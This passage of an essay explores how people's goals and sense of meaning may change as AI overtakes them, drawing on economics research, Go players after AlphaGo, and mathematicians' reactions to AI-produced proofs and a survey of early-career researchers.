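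Her position may be a long way off for most people. In a talk on human life in a post-AGI world, the economist Tyler Cowen predicts that total leisure will eventually increase but that many jobs will still require humans. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can.) He expects the stakes to be so high for the rest of his listeners' lives that they will have more meaning than they can cope with. He says that AI has made him busier. His forecast is about people who can still use AI to get more done, so it could be correct without answering Vinge, who was asking about a time when the machines can operate without us.

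Amodei's emphasis on relationships is becoming common. Collier's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* describes an "emerging consensus" that relationships are what will be left when machines can do everything else. In *Artificial Intelligence, Income, Employment, and Meaning*, Stevenson (2019) doubted that a robot caring for a bedridden old person could give the same joy as a human being.

Relationships are not entirely safe from competition, however. Greenberg told Bostrom about a friend who would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but who no longer felt that way about all her friends. Bostrom wondered whether the distaste many of us feel for artificial companions is just a hang-up of our generation. The father who cooks on Sundays may want his own children's company, however charming a machine is, but they might come to prefer their machines' company to his. He would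 then lose something he wanted, even though no machine had taken over his role.

### Income, work and meaning

The economist Betsey Stevenson reports in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* (2025) that income is a good guide to life satisfaction. Across countries, the correlation between average life satisfaction and the logarithm of income per head is about 0.8. On this logarithmic scale, doubling income from $10,000 to $20,000 a year goes with about the same gain in satisfaction as doubling it from $50,000 to $100,000. She and Justin Wolfers found no income above which the relationship clearly stops.

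In a Gallup survey of 132 countries, people in poor countries were more likely than those in rich ones to say their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that this difference disappeared once they took religion into account. So wealth may not reduce meaning directly, but there is no sign that it adds much. Within Japan, people with higher incomes report slightly more *ikigai*, a word for what makes life worth living, but volunteering and community involvement matter much more.

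Susskind (2023), in *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, collects evidence that many people don't get their meaning from work. In a survey of seventeen rich countries, only 25 per cent of adults mentioned their job when asked what gave their lives meaning. In Britain, almost 40 per cent of people think their work makes no meaningful contribution to the world. But losing a job lowers well-being substantially, even after researchers allow for the lost income. The economist Ioana Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, cites a study that found significantly higher mortality among people who had lost their jobs, though they had lost earnings too.

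Susskind describes the best-known case, the Austrian village of Marienthal. Its flax mill closed at the start of the Great Depression, and by 1932 three-quarters of the families had no one in work. Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that, despite their free time, people borrowed fewer library books, dropped out of political parties and even walked more slowly. But they were poor, and they lived in a society that expected adults to work. Susskind argues that findings from such a society may not hold in one where hardly anyone has a job.

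People who retire stop working without feeling that they have failed. Stevenson cites research showing that workers on lower incomes feel a greater sense of purpose after they retire, which suggests that people can find their lives more meaningful without a job. But retired people have usually spent decades being useful, and many still are. A grandmother who collects the children from school, for example, does something their parents would otherwise have to arrange.

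Marinescu's favourite example of *ikigai* is Hirayama, the hero of Wim Wenders's film *Perfect Days*, who cleans public toilets in Tokyo. He works with great care, listens to old cassettes and photographs trees. She argues that his happiness comes from his attitude and his wish to serve others, and has little to do with the particular job. She may be right that he would have been equally content as a gardener, but his work is also needed, because the toilets get dirty and people have to use them. If a robot cleaned each one perfectly just before he arrived, he could still enjoy the trees, but he probably couldn't go on scrubbing with the same satisfaction.

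### Household appliances as a precedent

Machines have already taken over a lot of work that gave people a recognised place in their families. Before washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food, Stevenson writes, women worked from dawn to dusk washing and mending clothes, beating rugs and cooking from raw ingredients. Appliances made these chores easier, but families came to expect whiter shirts and more elaborate dinners. In 1965, American mothers still did 32 hours of housework a week, more than mothers and fathers together do in recent figures.

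By then the work was also less necessary, and many women could no longer see what it was for. Betty Friedan called this "the problem that has no name" in 1963. She wanted women to use the time that machines could save them for education, public life, creative work and, in many cases, a job. The share of women who were in the labour force rose from under a third to 60 per cent by the end of the century. Germaine Greer said she hadn't fought to free women from vacuum cleaners just to put them on the board of Hoover. She thought the change had replaced one narrow measure of a woman's worth with another.

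This looks a lot like the case of the mother whose son no longer has asthma. Women still wanted clean clothes and healthy children, but providing them no longer seemed enough to fill a life. However, Stevenson tells this as history and doesn't try to separate the effect of appliances from other possible causes. Law and custom had kept women out of many jobs and limited their control over their own money, which could have made a housewife in 1963 miserable whether or not she had a washing machine.

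Marinescu points out that women's life satisfaction has fallen over the past few decades although their incomes have risen, both among mothers with jobs and among those at home. She suspects that society began to expect women to have both a successful career and a successful family. If so, changing expectations can make people less satisfied even as they get richer and have more choices. But many homes had appliances for years before this decline, so the decline is weak evidence about how machines affect people's purposes.

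Stevenson expects AI to follow the same course in offices, adding work at first because everyone will expect faster and more polished results. Cowen's busy schedule fits this. The pattern holds only when machines need people's help. The woman who loaded the washing machine had more loads to do when families wanted clean shirts every day. If a machine also collected, ironed and put away the shirts, families could raise their standards as high as they liked without giving her any work.

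Men's experience may be closer to what Vinge imagined. As physical strength became less valuable, many men found it hard to turn their skills into a living or a position that others respected. Stevenson writes that when men lost their jobs, they too often withdrew from their other roles as partners, fathers and neighbours. She thinks society should give more recognition to roles such as carer, mentor and friend. That could help a great deal while machines do most of the paid work and people still rely on one another for the rest.

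Friedan's readers could look for new purposes in schools, offices and hospitals because those places still needed them. The example of household appliances therefore doesn't show what would happen if people stopped relying on one another in that way. A closer parallel would be a woman who took Friedan's advice, trained as a doctor and arrived at the hospital to find machines already looking after all the patients.

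## What happened to players and mathematicians when machines overtook them

Nobody has yet lived in a world where machines can reach any stated goal, but machines have already overtaken some people at the thing they do best. Chess players have lived with this since about the turn of the century, Go players since 2016 and mathematicians since this year. In all three fields, analysis became easy to get while people's minds stayed the same. The players' and mathematicians' experience is therefore a partial test of whether computation by itself changes what people want. The results are hard to interpret because new methods, ruined careers and lost reasons for taking part can all look like new final goals.

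### Players who carried on

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat any human player. People kept playing. In December 2022 the website Chess.com announced that it had 100 million members, though many of those accounts are probably idle. The pandemic and a popular television drama about a chess prodigy brought in a lot of newcomers. Most of them could never have beaten a grandmaster, so the existence of stronger machines made little difference to them.

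Professional players of Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess, stayed ahead of computers until 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen instead. If the chance was 49 per cent after the player's move and 52 per cent after the program's, the player's move was three percentage points worse.

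The quality of professional Go players' moves stayed roughly level for 66 years, then began to rise after AlphaGo's victories. Players also made more moves that nobody had made in a recorded game, and Shin and colleagues found that this novelty was associated with the improvement. According to Kowatek's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*, the new moves came early in the game. Players can most easily use moves they prepared at home at that stage, so many of the new moves may have been a program's ideas rather than their own.

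The professionals' methods changed a great deal, but it is harder to tell from their moves why they played. Many evidently still wanted to win, since they made the effort to learn from the programs, but the programs could have improved their play even if they cared less than before. Discouraged players might also have quit, leaving keener ones who raised the average standard of play.

### Lee Sedol and the meaning of "the best"

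Lee himself submitted his resignation to the Korea Baduk Association, which oversees professional Go in South Korea, on 19 November 2019, aged 36. American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol retirement reported worldwide* (2019) credits him with 18 international and 32 domestic victories in a 24-year career. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one again through frantic efforts, he would not be at the top, because there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had predicted that he would beat AlphaGo, according to *Is AI Making Mastery Obsolete?*, but he won only one of the five games. He attributed that win to a bug in Google's program, CNN (2019) reported.

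Until 2016, the best human Go player was also the best Go player of any kind, so professionals who wanted to be the best in the world did not need to choose between the two. AlphaGo separated the goals. Lee's remarks suggest that he had wanted to be the best of any kind, or at least that he decided so afterwards, and he could no longer reach that goal. Professionals who went on competing for human titles could be satisfied with being the best human, which was still possible. The players' situation was much like that of de Blanc's machine, which had to reinterpret its goal when its corridor turned out to be longer than in its original model.

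Lee seems to have retired because he still wanted to be the best and no longer could be. AlphaGo may not have been his only reason, since he retired more than three years after the match, at 36, an age when many top Go players are already in decline.

Go players who were content with human titles could still compete for them after programs overtook them, because tournaments can ban computers and a win over another person counts even if a program would have played better. Mathematicians have no such rule, so once a machine has proved a theorem, no mathematician can be the first to prove it.

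### A forecast about what mathematicians would value

Before AI could do research, the number theorist Akshay Venkatesh, who had won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, was asking what makes a mathematical statement interesting and how that might change once machines could prove things. His essay on automation was the subject of a 2022 symposium in Toronto, which the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *OK Google, Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* calls a "wake-up call". The abstract of one talk, the Fields Institute's *Tacit knowledge and partial automation in mathematics*, notes that he drew attention to how mathematicians negotiate the value of results and reach a consensus. The speaker planned to show that their valuations had shifted before, for example in debates over whether some kinds of proof are better than others.

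Automation could cause another shift. Mathematicians admire a theorem partly because talented people have tried and failed to prove it. If a machine can prove it in an afternoon, they may realize that they admired the difficulty more than the theorem, or they may still find the theorem beautiful.

In the abstract of the Fields Institute talk *Is mathematical interest just a matter of taste?*, another speaker argues that the ability to prove statements is closely tied to the ability to judge which ones are interesting. The speaker rejects the idea that computers would be good at proving statements but would need people, with their sense of beauty, to tell them what to prove. A program that couldn't tell an interesting statement from a boring one would be extremely limited in what it could prove, presumably because a long proof requires many decisions about which intermediate results are worth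 having. If so, machines that prove hard theorems must already have some of what Agrawal and colleagues call opportunity judgment.

Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, liked the attention to value for a different reason. In Silicon Reckoner's *Notes from the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium*, he wrote that it allowed people to see mathematics as "a complex way of life" instead of an industry producing theorems for an imaginary market.

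Venkatesh (2025) later strengthened the forecast, though he gave no date. *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines* predicts that automated reasoning would change "not only how we do mathematics, but what it is", and that mathematicians would have to renegotiate this among themselves and with society.

### From "quite safe" to the Riemann hypothesis

As late as February 2026, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer thought mathematics was "quite safe", because he had seen no plausible example of a language model coming up with a genuinely new idea. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog that quoted him, agreed but warned that this could quickly change, comparing AI at the time to a graduate student early in her career.

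In July, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that its Claude Fable model had found a counterexample in higher dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, an old question about when polynomial maps can be reversed. Soon afterwards, OpenAI announced that a model had solved ten major open problems. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reported both announcements. In early August, leading mathematicians met at OpenAI's San Francisco offices to discuss what would be left for them to do, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026). On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize.

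Then, on 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It said that a single AI agent had produced almost every one of them from a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the problems and special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI supplied a complete proof for 42 per cent of the problems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which is normal at the frontier of mathematics.

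The model had attempted about 4,000 problems and made progress on roughly one in eleven. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. If failures cost as much as successes, all the attempts together cost between $400,000 and $4 million. A young mathematician who later answered a survey put the cost of a postdoctoral researcher at $40,000 a year. At that rate, the same money would pay for between 10 and 100 postdoctoral researchers for a year.

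In November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis in about six weeks. It implies the original Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the Fields medallist Terence Tao had guessed only a month earlier that people and AI would settle it together around 2050. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. Members of the Lean community compiled it independently and it passed every check, but nobody had yet understood it. Mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere started writing a guide that people could read.

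Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but those who want to understand why have 17 million lines of code and must wait for the guide or help to write it. Before November, a mathematician working on the problem could want to know whether it was true and to understand why without noticing that these were different goals.

### What mathematicians say their field is for

Many mathematicians responded that understanding had been the aim all along. In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Tarik Aougab (2026), of Haverford College, considers the opposite view, that only truth matters, whoever or whatever finds it. He writes that a society that believed this should divide its mathematics budget among people, computer models and planks of wood according to how much truth each could produce. He rejects the view because he thinks mathematics is by definition a human practice. But a definition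 can't settle the matter, since someone who cares only about truth could give up the word "mathematics" and keep funding the machines.

Nicholas Williams, one of the mathematicians quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), wrote that "the end goal must always be human understanding". He also felt that the ability to solve problems no longer marked someone out as a mathematician, and that this was sad for people who like solving them.

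Some mathematicians had stated this aim before machines took over the other one. Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, said in June that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding, in comments that Leiden University (2026) published about a new declaration on AI and mathematics. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, said much the same that month, and his remarks from 2022 suggest a similar view. But mathematicians could already see AI coming by June, so only the 2022 remarks are good evidence of what they wanted beforehand.

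Moritz Kaßmann, a German mathematician whom DeepTech quotes, said that until the end of August the main standard for appointments and promotions was who had proved a theorem first. He wants universities to give more weight to clear explanation, building a community and opening new directions. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect the profession to move in a similar direction, away from an "ownership culture" of priority and publication records and towards understanding, judgment and communication. These reforms would bring incentives into line with the goals of mathematicians who always wanted understanding most, but would ask any who mainly wanted to be first to adopt a new goal.

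Understanding has an advantage as a goal because a machine can't do it on someone's behalf. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) also gives a practical reason to value it, which is that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could use them to do all sorts of new things. He admits that this reason disappears for anyone happy to let AI models understand and apply the ideas as well. The practical case for human understanding may therefore not last long, but people who want to understand for its own sake don't depend on it.

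Not everyone thinks mathematicians should fall back on what machines can't do. In the same collection of reactions, Roman Sauer said he was stunned to find one of his favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He concluded that defending whatever mathematicians now regard as human qualities would force them into a diminishing role, and he wants them to broaden their idea of what a mathematician does. Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields medallist who welcomed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a good omen, is more confident about human qualities. He told reporters that people's taste in choosing problems to study would become the hardest ability to replace. The speaker who argued in 2022 that taste and the ability to prove things go together would presumably disagree.

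Henry Wilton made a different complaint in Proofs and Prompts. He described open problems as a resource that mathematicians had built up over decades or centuries, and that gives the field structure, long-term goals and a way to measure progress. He wrote that "the value they have is the value we have given them". On this account, OpenAI had used up part of a community's purpose without persuading anyone that the problems were not worth solving. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics went further and condemned the release, saying that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson imagined the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Ramanujan who had asked him to prove his bizarre identities.

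### The survey of young mathematicians

Mathematicians who publish their reactions may not be typical. A better source is *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), a survey by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three graduate students at MIT. They collected anonymous answers from 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. Almost all of them answered before the release of 6 October. These figures come from Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026):

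| Subject | Unfavourable answer | Favourable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% said it had fallen | 9% said it had risen |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76% expected it to be harder | 7% expected it to be easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% felt less motivated | 10% felt more motivated |
| Using AI for research | 55% disliked it | 31% liked it |

Respondents chose to take part, and the three researchers warn that the sample doesn't represent mathematicians in general. DeepTech reports that they had planned a small questionnaire in their own department, to gather material for a letter about the problems AI was causing. People with no complaint had less reason to reply, so the true share of young mathematicians thinking of leaving could be well below 70 per cent.

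Although 81 per cent had considered changing their plans because of AI, only 8 per cent had decided to do so. Another 56 per cent were undecided.

The answers on motivation come closest to showing a change in what people want, but a mathematician can lose motivation and still care about mathematics. She may think that AI will reach her result first, or that nobody will hire her for it. One respondent asked why a university would pay $40,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher when it could give a professor $2,000 worth of AI. DeepTech also reports that more than 60 per cent of respondents who used AI for research paid for their own subscriptions, although most users disliked it. About 17 per cent of all respondents paid $200 a month, most of them apparently because they feared falling behind, much as Lanier's borrowers took out loans for the sake of their credit scores.

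Mathematicians with secure jobs offer a rough check on the career explanation, because they have little reason to worry about finding a first job. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, said after the October release that he had cried so much that he woke his daughter. *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) quotes him as saying, "They have annihilated my field of research." Steven Strogatz, of Cornell University, described enormous grief but also days of exhilaration. Matt Baker, another established mathematician, finds AI a "fantastic tool" at this stage of his career. He writes in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker, 2026) that he has used it to prove new theorems, write software and proofread exams. All three had built their lives around mathematics, so their reactions may differ because they loved different parts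 of the work.

Aaronson seems to have lost something more specific, the expectation of being needed. After the September announcement, he wrote that he never expected to prove another theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it" (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?*, 2026). He can still prove theorems, just as the village doctor could still see patients after a machine had made her unnecessary.

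### Wanting to understand and wanting to find out

When Brandenberger and her colleagues asked why people had chosen mathematics, the most common answers were to understand a field deeply and to create or appreciate beauty, followed by solving problems. Yet about 76 per cent of those who answered said they would be unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on. Eighty-six people said they would be very unhappy, and six said they would be very happy. If understanding mattered most to them, we might expect more of them to welcome a proof they could read.

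Some would be unhappy because they had lost a publication. Others, like the malaria scientist who wanted to defeat the disease herself, may have wanted more than they wrote on the form. One respondent gave a better explanation, comparing a proof supplied by AI to a bridge between two mountain tops. Every plank is sound and anyone can walk across, but someone who has never touched the rock in the valley won't understand why the bridge has to be there. On this view, mathematicians come to understand a proof by searching for it, and a machine that provides the answer removes their reason to search.

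Mathematicians can still work on a problem after a machine has solved it. Students have always learned by working through problems that other people solved long ago, and a patient mathematician could leave a machine's proof unread while she looked for her own. But she would find it much harder to keep this up for five years, knowing that the answer was available and that nobody would credit her for finding it again.

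The three researchers also asked about "proof digestion", which means turning machine proofs into clear explanations, new concepts and textbooks. Some senior mathematicians have suggested it as the profession's future. More than half of the respondents said they would leave the profession if this were the only work left. That is surprising because they came to mathematics for understanding, and digesting proofs would give them plenty of it. But some doubted that anyone would pay large numbers of young people to do the work, and expected AI to take it over soon. Researchers could find out whether respondents objected to the work itself by asking in a future survey whether they would accept a permanent, well-paid job doing it.

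So far, the survey results can be explained without any change in final goals. The respondents could have wanted understanding, beauty and discovery as much in September as they did before July, but with less hope of getting them. Nobody has asked the same people before and after, and a few months is a short time to abandon an ambition; Lee took over three years to retire. Opinion can also change quickly in the other direction. A reporter for Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians in the summer, before the Millennium Prize result, and was surprised to find many of them optimistic.

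The German Mathematical Society insisted in November that mathematics, unlike a board game, is not a closed system that training can exhaust. This is true, so nobody will run out of theorems to prove. But that doesn't help someone who wants to be the first to solve a problem if machines can solve each one sooner. People are better off in board games in this respect, because the games are closed and the players can agree to exclude machines.

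Some mathematicians are trying to make a similar agreement. Chu (2026) reports in *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* that a panel at MIT in November discussed "AI vegans", who do their research without AI. A mathematician who gives up AI alone still has to compete with colleagues who use it, and promises between colleagues are hard to enforce. One respondent to the survey described a visitor whose hosts shared a problem they had been working on for months. They all agreed to work on it together without AI. A few days after the visit, he emailed the head of the group a complete proof that an AI had written. The group could decline to invite him again, but the problem had already been solved.
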